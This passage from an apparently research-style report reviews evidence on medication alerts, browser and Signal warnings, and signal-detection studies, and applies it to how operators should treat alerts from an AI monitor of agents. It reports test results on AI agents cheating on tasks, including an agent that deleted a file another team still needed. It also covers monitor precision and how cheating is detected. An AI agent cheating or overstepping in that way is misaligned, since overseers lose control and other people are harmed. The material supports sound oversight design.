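The most favourable evidence for good display comes from a much larger data set, the 50,788 drug-interaction alerts from three settings that Seidling, Phansalkar and colleagues (2011) analysed in *Factors influencing alert acceptance*. They related acceptance to ten possible influences, and display quality had the strongest association of those they report, with an odds ratio of 4.75. If clinicians accept an alert 20% of the time, the odds of acceptance are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.75 gives odds of about 1.19, or an acceptance rate of 54%.

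This doesn't mean that a hospital could raise acceptance from 20% to 54% by improving its display, because hospitals with well-designed alerts may also have better databases, fewer trivial warnings or staff who trust the software more. The statistical model adjusted for several such differences, including the quality of the medical knowledge behind the alerts, but not for anything the researchers didn't measure. The tens of thousands of alerts also came from only three settings, which limited the variety of displays. The Buenos Aires trial avoided differences between hospitals by comparing two displays in the same hospital with the same database, and the redesigned alert had the lower acceptance rate.

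Clinicians accepted only 1.4% of alerts that didn't interrupt their work, a far lower rate than for alerts that did. A notice in the corner of a dashboard may be more pleasant than a pop-up, but it could have almost no effect.

### Better display or fewer alerts?

A 2015 software change at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston helps separate the effect of an alert's design from the effect of the number of alerts. The hospital replaced its home-grown record system with a commercial one from Epic. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the six months before the switch with the six months after. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance of alerts in the top two severity levels fell from 30.7% to 7.6%.

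Some of the extra alerts were probably less important, so clinicians may have been right to override them. But acceptance also fell for identical drug pairs. For ciprofloxacin and warfarin, it dropped from 31.7% to 17.9%, even though this pair produced fewer alerts (341, down from 419).

The hospital later stopped showing the least severe alerts automatically, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts without changing the design of the others. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of the middle level from 6.9% to 9.2%. If volume had caused most of the original fall, this change should have reversed more of it. But clinicians who had already lost trust in the alerts might not have regained it, so volume may have contributed more to the fall than the small recovery suggests.

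Wright and colleagues think how the alerts fitted into clinicians' work was probably the main cause. The old system warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug, while the new one waited until they were ready to sign the order and were more committed to it. The old system required a reason for overriding a medium-severity alert, whereas the new one let doctors override a whole batch with a single click. The old system also made the most dangerous combinations impossible to order, so its 100% acceptance rate for those alerts doesn't show how persuasive they were.

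A hospital in Baltimore also tried showing fewer alerts, by removing warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) reports that overall acceptance of alerts rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Among orders that triggered a single alert, acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of these alerts that clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175 because far fewer appeared. The researchers couldn't tell severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, so clinicians may have responded to the severe ones as they had before. The change didn't make clinicians more attentive to allergy alerts either, as acceptance of those fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

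Stricter controls seem to have larger effects. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 54.2% of those that triggered warnings and 1% of those that triggered reminders. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each level, so the levels differed in more than strictness.

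*Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, an analysis of 162 randomised trials, found that the odds of success were 11 times as high for systems that required a reason for overriding advice. The true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 64, and the trials didn't randomly assign this feature. The analysis also found that systems evaluated by their own developers had more than four times the odds of success, which is a reason for caution about redesign experiments. The Veterans Affairs and Buenos Aires teams both tested their own designs.

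### A checklist for medication alerts

Evaluators who want something more specific than Nielsen's list can use I-MeDeSA, an instrument that Zachariah, Phansalkar and colleagues (2011) developed for drug-interaction alerts. It has 26 yes-or-no questions under nine principles and takes about 20 minutes per system. Evaluators check, for example, whether the alert names both drugs, recommends an action, appears as soon as the doctor chooses the drug, and lets the doctor carry out the recommendation from within the alert.

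Many of I-MeDeSA's questions overlap with Nielsen's heuristics. Naming the danger and the remedy fits his rule on error messages, keeping relevant information within reach fits recognition rather than recall, and a button that carries out the advice fits efficiency of use. I-MeDeSA adds detailed requirements for timing and for showing which alerts are most severe. It has no question about undoing a mistaken response, which Nielsen's rule on user control covers.

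Zachariah and colleagues thought false alarms, habituation and users' mental models might affect acceptance, but left all three out of their scoring because they were hard to quantify. The score therefore doesn't account for how often an alert is wrong.

Their validation showed that two reviewers gave similar answers for the same system and that a newer system outscored an older one, as the researchers had predicted, but it didn't test whether higher scores lead to better prescribing. *Do user preferences align with human factors assessment scores of drug–drug interaction alerts?* (2019) came a little closer to testing the alerts' effect on users, by scoring seven systems used in Australia and asking 53 doctors and pharmacists to rank screenshots of the systems' alerts. The correlation between scores and rankings was only 0.18, though with seven systems even a fairly strong relationship could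 go undetected. A mock-up built to satisfy the checklist's visual requirements did get the best average ranking.

Doctors in the Buenos Aires trial rated the new alert as more useful than the old one but overrode it more often, so clinicians who prefer an alert won't necessarily follow it. *Alerts for community pharmacist-provided medication therapy management* (2019) used a modified I-MeDeSA for a heuristic evaluation and recommended several improvements, but nobody had yet tested them.

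The checklist can still expose serious gaps. In *Assessing Medication CDS Usability* (2025), ten US outpatient clinics, each with a different record system, used a shorter version to assess a high-severity alert. They scored 62% on average, and at four of them clinicians could bypass the alert without any safeguard.

### Was accepting the alert the right decision?

Most of these studies count acceptance as success, but doctors can accept more alerts while making worse decisions. Suppose 20 of every 100 alerts concern a real danger and the other 80 are false alarms. With an old design, doctors accept 16 of the 20 real alerts and 4 of the false alarms. With a new design, they accept 18 of the real alerts and 32 of the false alarms. Acceptance has risen from 20% to 50%, but the number of correct decisions, including dismissed false alarms, has fallen from 92 to 66. The new design could still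 be better if a missed danger does far more harm than a needless change of drug.

Alerts often flag harmless situations even when their medical facts are correct. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most of the alerts it examined had appropriate content, but many weren't relevant to the patient. Overriding a factually correct alert can therefore be the right decision, as it was for the support manager when a contract covered the customer survey's data.

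Clinicians seem to take the patient's history into account. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process these drugs slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before and, by subtraction, 96% when they hadn't. Having tolerated a drug before is a reason to continue it, though the acceptance figures don't show whether continuing was safe.

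Designers can also raise acceptance by making an alert more persuasive. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) designed 11 types of alert with cues meant to build trust. In a laboratory study, physicians were less likely to override alerts that combined an expert's endorsement with data than they were to override standard alerts. Such a cue could help when an alert is right, but showing one on every alert would also make an AI monitor's false alarms more convincing.

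### Alerts from prediction models

Drug-interaction alerts usually come from fixed rules. Hospitals also use machine-learning models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts from these models are more like those from an AI monitor. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

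Some of these models are too inaccurate for a better display to make them useful. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), a review, cites an independent evaluation of Epic's widely used sepsis model, in which the model detected only 33% of cases and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals train on their own data, but few evaluations of it exist.

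Results for other models are more encouraging. The same review describes TREWS, a sepsis warning system that researchers studied across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how quickly clinicians responded. Clinicians on an overstretched ward might respond late and also give worse care in other ways, which would make the alerts look more effective than they were.

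*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) reports on an emergency department that introduced a sepsis alert for nurses. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and compliance with the standard set of treatments rose by 5 points, though other changes over the same period could have contributed. Neither study compared two displays of the same prediction, so the studies are evidence that a model's alerts can help patients, but not that redesigning those alerts would help more.

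*The ICE-AKI study* (2018) tested alerts for patients who had a sudden kidney injury or were at risk of one. The designers used red and amber, placed the alerts prominently on the screen and set the threshold to limit false alarms. They also built the alerts into the staff's normal work and included recommendations. Despite this careful design, staff submitted the electronic form for the recommended care in only 15% to 26% of cases.

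## Does explaining a risk in plain words change what non-experts do?

Plain wording could help a support manager much more than it helps doctors, who usually know what the drugs in an alert do. But it can only improve decisions if people who understand a warning act differently. Web browsers provide some of the best evidence, because their makers have shown different warnings to ordinary people and recorded how many followed the advice. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) treats understanding a warning (comprehension) and following its advice (adherence) as separate goals for Firefox, and the research suggests that a designer can achieve one without the other.

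### What a certificate warning means

When a browser opens a secure website, it encrypts the connection and checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. If the certificate has expired, belongs to a different address or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't trust, the browser stops and shows a warning. Someone, such as the operator of a fake café Wi-Fi network, may be intercepting the connection to read or change the data. More often, the website's owner has set up the certificate incorrectly. The browser can't tell these cases apart, and real attacks are rare, as Akhawe, Amann and colleagues point out.

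In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues set out what users would need to understand to make a good decision. (SSL is an older name for the system that encrypts web traffic.) The danger comes from the network, not the website, so users should consider whether they trust the Wi-Fi. An attacker could access the user's data on that website, including data already stored there, but not files on the computer. A warning on a bank's website is more worrying than one on a hobby site, because banks rarely make mistakes with certificates. Some people in earlier interviews had instead thought they could ignore a warning on a bank's website because banks have good security.

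### Clearer text and a more forceful design

Chrome's old warning was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and had a paragraph about security credentials and the computer's operating system. Felt and colleagues, who mostly worked at Google, changed the title to "Your connection is not private" and replaced the paragraph with one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at about an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

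The team then collected 7,537 answers to short survey questions about pictures of warnings, some with the new text and others with text from four browsers. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email", compared with 37.7% for Chrome's old text. But the only other option was that the computer might get malware, so people could have scored 50% by guessing.

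The new text did not help people work out which data was at risk. When the picture showed a bank's website, only 18% chose bank statements, the same as with the old text, and most thought the hacker could also see documents on their computer. With either text, people correctly rated an attack as more likely on a banking site than on a film site, but they could have done so just by assuming that hackers prefer banks.

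Felt and colleagues had also redesigned the warning's appearance to favour the safe choice, an approach they call opinionated design. Leaving the site took one click on a bright blue button. To continue, users had to click "Advanced" and then a grey text link. For a month in 2014, the team randomly assigned some users of Chrome's test versions to one of four warnings:

| Text | Design | Adherence (people left the site) | Warnings shown |
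|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 percentage points. If we treat each warning as an independent case, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 points, so the true effect could be zero. The continue button was slightly larger with the new text, which may have hidden a small benefit. Adding the new design raised adherence by another 26 points. Google then released the grey version to everyone, and adherence rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain the increase.

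The experiment had no group with the old text and the new design, so the design may have worked partly because the text was short enough to take in at a glance. But the more readable text had almost no effect on what people did until the buttons changed too.

The results also don't show whether people made better decisions, because Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks. If users were equally likely to leave whether or not there was an attack, their hit rate and false-alarm rate would both have risen from 30.9% to 58.3%. Discrimination (d') would be zero with either warning, while bias (c) would move from +0.50 to −0.21, meaning that users had become more willing to leave. The wallet experiment is better evidence of improved judgement because people refused dangerous requests more often and harmless ones less often, although it was much smaller and was simulated.

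### Why people heed some warnings and not others

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded responses to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. They report click-through rates, the share of warnings that people bypassed. Subtracting these from 100% gives adherence:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake) | 90.9% | 82.0% |
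| Certificate | 67.0% | 29.8% |

Malware and phishing warnings in both browsers were based on Google's list of dangerous sites and were almost always right, while certificate warnings were often false alarms. People may have had good reason to take certificate warnings less seriously, though the data can't show whether the ones they ignored were false alarms.

The 37-point gap between the browsers' certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Chrome didn't let users bypass warnings on certain important sites, including PayPal and Twitter, so those cases didn't count. If users would always have turned back from these sites, leaving them out could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

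Firefox also remembered when a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times. In Firefox, this person sees two warnings and heeds one, an adherence rate of 50%. In Chrome, they see ten warnings and heed one, a rate of 10%. A company comparing two AI dashboards by how often operators override alerts could be misled in the same way if only one dashboard repeats alerts.

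In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues measured how much design contributed by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome, which raised adherence from 32.1% to 43.9%. They estimated that Firefox's final confirmation box, which the copy lacked, would have added up to 8 points, so design explained between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers. Adding a picture of a policeman, a criminal or a traffic light to Chrome's own warning changed adherence by at most 1.4 points. An extra click deterred few people, since 98% of those who took the first step toward bypassing the copied warning also took the second.

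Users rarely looked for more information. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". This is a problem for the redesigned support alert, which keeps the access log and checking instructions behind links.

Laboratory studies had found that people ignored warnings more often. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) showed 100 people certificate warnings while they looked up information online. On a bank's website, 90% ignored the warning in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, and 55% ignored the one in Firefox 3. When other researchers repeated the study, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In the field, people ignored a third of warnings in a later version of Firefox. Experiments with staged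 alerts may therefore underestimate how careful people are when their own data is at risk.

### Safe behaviour without understanding

A warning can protect people who misunderstand it. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) invited 60 people to what looked like a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email and found a fake message about the order, with a link to a phishing site that asked for their password.

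| Warning | Participants | Entered their details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 (45%) |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| None | 10 | 9 (90%) |

The passive warning was a small box that offered no choices and could take five seconds to appear. If people had started typing by then, their keystrokes closed it, and six of the ten missed it at least once. It was no more effective than having no warning, much like the medical alerts that didn't interrupt clinicians.

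Both interrupting warnings made people choose whether to continue, but Internet Explorer's looked like the browser's certificate warning for less serious problems. Half the people who saw it said they recognised it, and several said they always ignored such messages. One person who trusted the warning still went ahead, reasoning that if the browser allowed it, "it couldn't be that bad". An operator could draw the same conclusion from a button marked "Send the email anyway".

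Participants used the browser they already had at home, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the results. But the interviews show that people could heed a warning without understanding it. Nearly a third of the people who heeded a warning thought that leaving the site would cancel their order, because they still believed the email was real. Two others closed the window without reading the warning, clicked the link again, and repeated this four or five times before deciding the site was broken. They were safe because the easiest response was also the right one, which Egelman and colleagues call "failing safely".

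### Explaining the choice in Signal

The messaging app Signal is a good test of the alternative, explaining a risk and letting people decide. Signal encrypts messages with keys that it gets from a server. An attacker who controlled the server could substitute a different key and read the conversation. To rule this out, two people can compare a "safety number" that Signal derives from their keys, by scanning a code in person or reading the number out over the phone. Signal notifies them when the number changes, although this usually happens because someone has reinstalled the app.

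Wu, Gatrell and colleagues (2019), in *Something isn't secure, but I'm not sure how that translates*, first tested Signal's existing notifications on 45 pairs of people, mostly students. Each pair chatted about a made-up holiday while the researchers simulated an attack. Only five pairs compared their safety numbers. Some participants thought a changed safety number meant that security had improved.

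The researchers then rewrote the messages using principles from risk communication, the study of how to inform the public about dangers. They renamed the comparison a "privacy check". The new message explained why Signal recommended the check and what it would involve, and offered two buttons, "Get started" and "Not now". People who chose "Not now" saw advice to avoid sensitive topics until they had done the check.

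With the redesign, 6 of 15 new pairs completed the check (40%, up from 11%). Among participants who answered a question about the check's purpose, 8 of 16 were fully correct, compared with 4 of 25 before. The difference in completed checks would be unlikely by chance (p is about 0.02 in a simple test), but Wu and colleagues tested the two designs one after the other instead of randomly assigning people to them. The redesign also always interrupted the conversation, while one of the three original notifications did not. Even if all five original successes came from the 30 pairs who were interrupted, their completion rate would be 17%, well below 40%.

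Better wording did not prevent serious mistakes. In three more pairs, one person pressed "Match" without comparing the numbers, and at least one of these people thought the button would run the comparison. Signal then displayed a message confirming that the conversation was private, even though a simulated attack was under way. The radiotherapy machine's screen was also falsely reassuring.

Wu and colleagues didn't want everyone to do the check. Some participants understood the risk and decided that the check wasn't worth the trouble for holiday photos. They would count as failures in an adherence rate, although their decision may have been sensible. Others may have misjudged their options. Only 2 of the 20 people who had noticed a threat mentioned the check when asked how they would protect themselves in future, and one participant planned to switch to Facebook Messenger, which didn't encrypt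 messages end to end by default at the time.

### "Could be", 15% or 15 in 100

A plain explanation also has to convey how likely the danger is. Of the five warning texts that Felt and colleagues surveyed, four used words such as "may", "might" or "could", and none gave a number. The redesigned support alert could express the likelihood in any of three ways. These use the earlier example of a company that found 15% of similar alerts to be real trouble:

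| Format | Text in the alert |
|---|---|
| Words | This email could be a data leak. |
| Percentage | There is a 15% chance that this email is a data leak. |
| Natural frequency | Of every 100 past alerts like this one, 15 were data leaks. |

Verbal descriptions of risk are easy to read, but readers have to guess the probability. One manager might take "could be" to mean one chance in fifty, and another, one in two. In the Signal study, most people understood that the message described a potential threat, but a couple thought Signal had confirmed one.

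A percentage is more precise, but readers may not know what it is a percentage of. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of leaks and 10% of harmless emails, and 1% of all emails are leaks. A manager given these figures could easily conclude that a flagged email is 80% likely to be a leak. Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one whole group, make the correct answer easier to see. Out of 1,000 emails, 10 are leaks, and the monitor flags 8 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 harmless emails. So 8 of the 107 flagged emails are leaks, or about 7.5%.

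This makes natural frequencies a sensible choice for explaining a monitor's accuracy. The browser and Signal experiments didn't vary how the warning expressed the likelihood, so they don't show whether natural frequencies lead to better decisions. A manager who correctly repeats "15 in 100" on a comprehension test would still have to decide whether that likelihood is high enough to hold up an email.

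If every alert carries the same line, "15 in 100", the manager may become more or less willing to intervene in general (a change in bias), but the line does not help them tell one alert from another (discrimination). The figure can improve discrimination only if it differs between alerts, for example 3 in 100 for emails to known suppliers and 40 in 100 for emails to new addresses.

### Warnings about AI and warnings written by AI

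Recent experiments with AI systems also show that a warning can change what people understand without reliably changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tends to tell people what they want to hear. A label that only identified the system as an AI had no useful effect. A label that described the behaviour and its impact changed how people saw the AI but didn't reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. One possible reason is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

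*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about manipulative AI shown in the middle of a conversation. One version made people less likely to comply with the AI, but they reported no greater awareness of its manipulation than people who saw no warning (3.12 with the warning and 3.51 without, on a scale of 1 to 7, a difference that could be due to chance).

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two experiments with 3,208 people. Short warnings cut the AI's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by 48.1%, and a specific warning worked no better than a general one. But being harder to persuade isn't always an improvement, because an AI's argument is sometimes sound, just as leaving a website isn't always the right response to a certificate warning.

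AI models can also write warnings tailored to each case. *APOLLO* (2024) used a GPT model to explain why particular emails looked like phishing, and compared these explanations with a manually written one and the standard warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. The study measured only how people perceived the warnings, so it can't show whether anyone would have avoided a fake site. In *PiMRef* (2025), ten people judged emails with the help of automatic explanations that highlighted who the sender claimed to be and what the email asked for. They rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, but all ten had backgrounds in computing. High ratings also don't guarantee that people will act on a warning, since doctors in Buenos Aires preferred an alert that they went on to override more often.

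### When should an alert steer people?

Design may change behaviour more than explanation does, but Wu and colleagues object to concentrating on design, such as making the safe button big and blue, because this assumes that the recommended action is right for everyone. Pushing everyone towards the same action gives less weight to differences in how much people value their privacy and their time. Even in the Hawaii conversation, one participant disliked the idea of someone listening in on a chat about fish, while others didn't mind.

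Felt and colleagues agree that it is better for people to understand a warning, but argue that the warning should at least guide them to safety when they don't. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reports that five adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities chose "Back to safety" when they faced a website security warning. One did so while distracted by a conversation, and another after her mother read out the names of both buttons. Requiring them to understand certificates first would have left them less safe. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) note that better design has led people to heed these warnings more often, but that many still don't understand them. The same argument therefore applies to much of the public.

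The objection about personal values is also weaker for the support manager, because the addresses belong to customers and the manager's own attitude to privacy is a poor reason to release them. A safe default still leaves the manager free to release the email, provided the button is easy to find. Hiding the button would be harder to defend, since some participants in Sunshine and colleagues' study found Firefox's warning so complicated to bypass that they asked to use another browser.

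Steering people toward the safe choice is much harder to justify when the alert is often wrong. Suppose a new design raises adherence to both real and false warnings from 31% to 58%, the same overall increase as Chrome's redesign. For every 1,000 warnings, 270 more people turn back. If 90% of the warnings are real, 243 of those people avoid a real threat and 27 stop needlessly. If only 2% are real, about 5 avoid a real threat and about 265 stop needlessly.

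Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let p be the share of alerts that are real (the monitor's precision), H the harm that stopping a real problem prevents, and C the cost of stopping something harmless. For people who can't tell the two apart, steering does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + H)

For example, if a leak would cost $20,000 and holding a harmless email costs $100 in delay, steering the manager toward holding the email makes sense when more than 0.5% of alerts are real. If shutting down the agent over a false alarm costs $5,000 in lost business, steering the manager toward "Stop the agent" makes sense only when more than 20% of alerts are real. If 15% are real, the company should make holding the email the default and leave the shutdown as an option.

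The calculation doesn't account for who is inconvenienced when people heed a warning. Google's researchers hoped that if more users turned away at certificate warnings, website owners would have a reason to fix their certificates. That could make the web safer for everyone, but in the meantime users lose access to harmless sites to put pressure on the owners. Similarly, a company that steers its staff toward stopping agents would make customers wait because of a risk that usually isn't there.

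## How do false alarms, rarity and repetition change the response to an alert?

Whether to steer operators toward caution depends on the monitor's precision, which depends partly on how often the monitored agent misbehaves. The same monitor can therefore be right in nearly every alert about one agent and wrong in most alerts about another.

### Why rare trouble means mostly false alarms

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 5% of good ones, where a run is one attempt at a task. It checks 10,000 runs from each of two agents. One agent misbehaves in 0.8% of its runs and the other in 50.9%.

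| | Agent that misbehaves in 0.8% of runs | Agent that misbehaves in 50.9% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 80 | 5,090 |
| Bad runs flagged | 72 | 4,581 |
| Good runs flagged | 496 | 246 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 13% | 95% |
| Share of unflagged runs that are bad | 0.08% | 10% |

The two rates come from a 25-scenario test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company Gray Swan publishes its safety test results, lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 on the same test. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

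Test scenarios don't give deployment rates, because they aren't a representative sample of the work that companies give their agents. Even small changes to a test can alter the rate it measures. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest warnings against cheating cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. That drop would lower our imaginary monitor's precision from 90% to 63% without any change to the monitor.

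The test results are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, the monitor's precision could be from 18% to 60%, so a company that relied on the test wouldn't know whether most alerts would be real or false.

A short formula shows which improvements would help most:

odds of trouble after an alert = odds before it × (monitor's hit rate ÷ monitor's false-alarm rate)

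For our monitor, the ratio in brackets is 90 ÷ 5, or 18. A rate of 0.8% means odds of 1 to 124, and multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 124, or a precision of about 13%. Catching every bad run would raise precision only to 14%, while reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.7% would raise it to about half. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, note that even very sensitive detectors often have low precision.

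The company also has to measure its monitor's hit rate, which it can't do from the alerts alone because they don't include the cases the monitor missed. The UK's AI Security Institute had this problem with a language model that checks other models' test runs for cheating. The institute ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had already identified and counted how many the monitor missed. It still treats its figures for cheating as lower bounds.

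### When the alarm sounds and when it is silent

Designers of alarm systems usually worry more about missing an emergency than about raising a false alarm. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, they therefore set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm. People who hear many false alarms may then respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. This response can be reasonable, since an operator who knows that 13% of alerts are real has grounds to treat each one with some doubt.

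False alarms can also affect what people do when there is no alarm. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, acting on a warning, from reliance, trusting that all is well when there is no warning. A support manager complies with an alert by holding an email, and relies on the monitor by leaving the agent's log unread because no alert has appeared.

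In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials.

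One group had no help, and the other three had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was always right, and the other two were right in 60% of trials. One of these two gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 safe trials but never missed a failure. The other missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

The d' values below are the researchers' own, while the last two columns follow from how often students agreed with each aid.

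| Aid | Students' d' | Failures they reported | Safe trials they reported as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | Not given | Not given |
| Always right | 3.20 | 96% | 7% |
| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 93% | 30% |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 96% | 18% |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. They still reported 93% of failures, so ignoring real alarms wasn't the main reason. They checked the gauge and rejected most of the false alarms, but accepted 35% of them. An alert that is often wrong can therefore do harm by misleading people as well as by teaching them to ignore it.

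False alarms also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. But their joystick errors during the quiet part of each trial averaged 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or no aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Students whose aid often missed failures had good reason to watch the gauge, and their errors averaged 182, though the difference from 243 could be due to chance.

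Eye movements suggest the same explanation. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while flying a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that when there were many false alarms, people looked more at the instruments that the alarms monitored and less at their other tasks.

Each of these aids made only one kind of error, which is unrealistic. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, used cues that made both kinds. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images shown for two seconds each. Before each image, a red cue meant the digit was probably there and a green cue meant it probably wasn't. The researchers measured how far each cue shifted a student's bias (c) from its level without cues.

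In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students relied on green cues in the first group but showed no reliance on them in the second. Raising the accuracy of green cues from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance with red ones, although with groups of about 15 people, a difference would have to be fairly large to show up.

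This could be a problem for an agent that rarely misbehaves. In the first table, only 13% of its alerts are real, but 99.9% of its unflagged runs are good. An operator who reacted like these students would lose trust in the monitor's silence when it is most reliable, and might spend hours reading harmless logs. However, half the trials in both experiments contained trouble, so neither experiment shows how people respond when trouble is rare.

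Wiczorek and colleagues also found that students in the groups with the best cues did worse than if they had simply obeyed the cues, reaching a d' of 2.39 in their final block instead of 3.03. A support manager may do better because the manager can check information the monitor doesn't have, such as whether a contract allows an export. A manager who can't check such information may only add errors by second-guessing the monitor.

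The cry-wolf effect doesn't appear in every study. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes driving-simulator studies in which more false alarms reduced compliance, and others in which they made little difference. In its own second experiment, people ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. Improving an alert's precision may therefore not be enough to make people use it.

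People can also keep following a useless warning. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a visual detection task with a warning light. Some of the warnings carried no useful information, but students kept responding to them throughout the experiment. They found a useless warning especially hard to ignore when the display integrated it with the other information. Nielsen's rule on recognition encourages designers to put everything an operator needs in one place. If they also put a meaningless anomaly score there, operators could give it more weight than it deserves.

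### Why people miss rare targets

An operator who investigates an alert often has to search for evidence, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a simplified version of screening airport luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

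In a follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and other colleagues found that rarity changed people's bias but not their discrimination. For example, if d' stays at 3, someone who finds 93% of targets would also report a target in about 6% of empty pictures. If that person became more reluctant to report anything, they might find only 70% of targets but give false alarms in less than 1% of empty pictures. Their c would rise from about 0 to about 1.

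This shift can be sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, because almost all the pictures are empty. It is dangerous when a miss does far more harm, as with a bomb in a suitcase or a leak of customer data.

Several attempts to reverse the shift failed in the 2007 experiments, but a short period of retraining worked. During the retraining, targets were common and people learned after each picture whether they had been right. They then kept a better cut-off when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. Since the retraining changed bias, a company that copied it should expect more false alarms as well as fewer misses.

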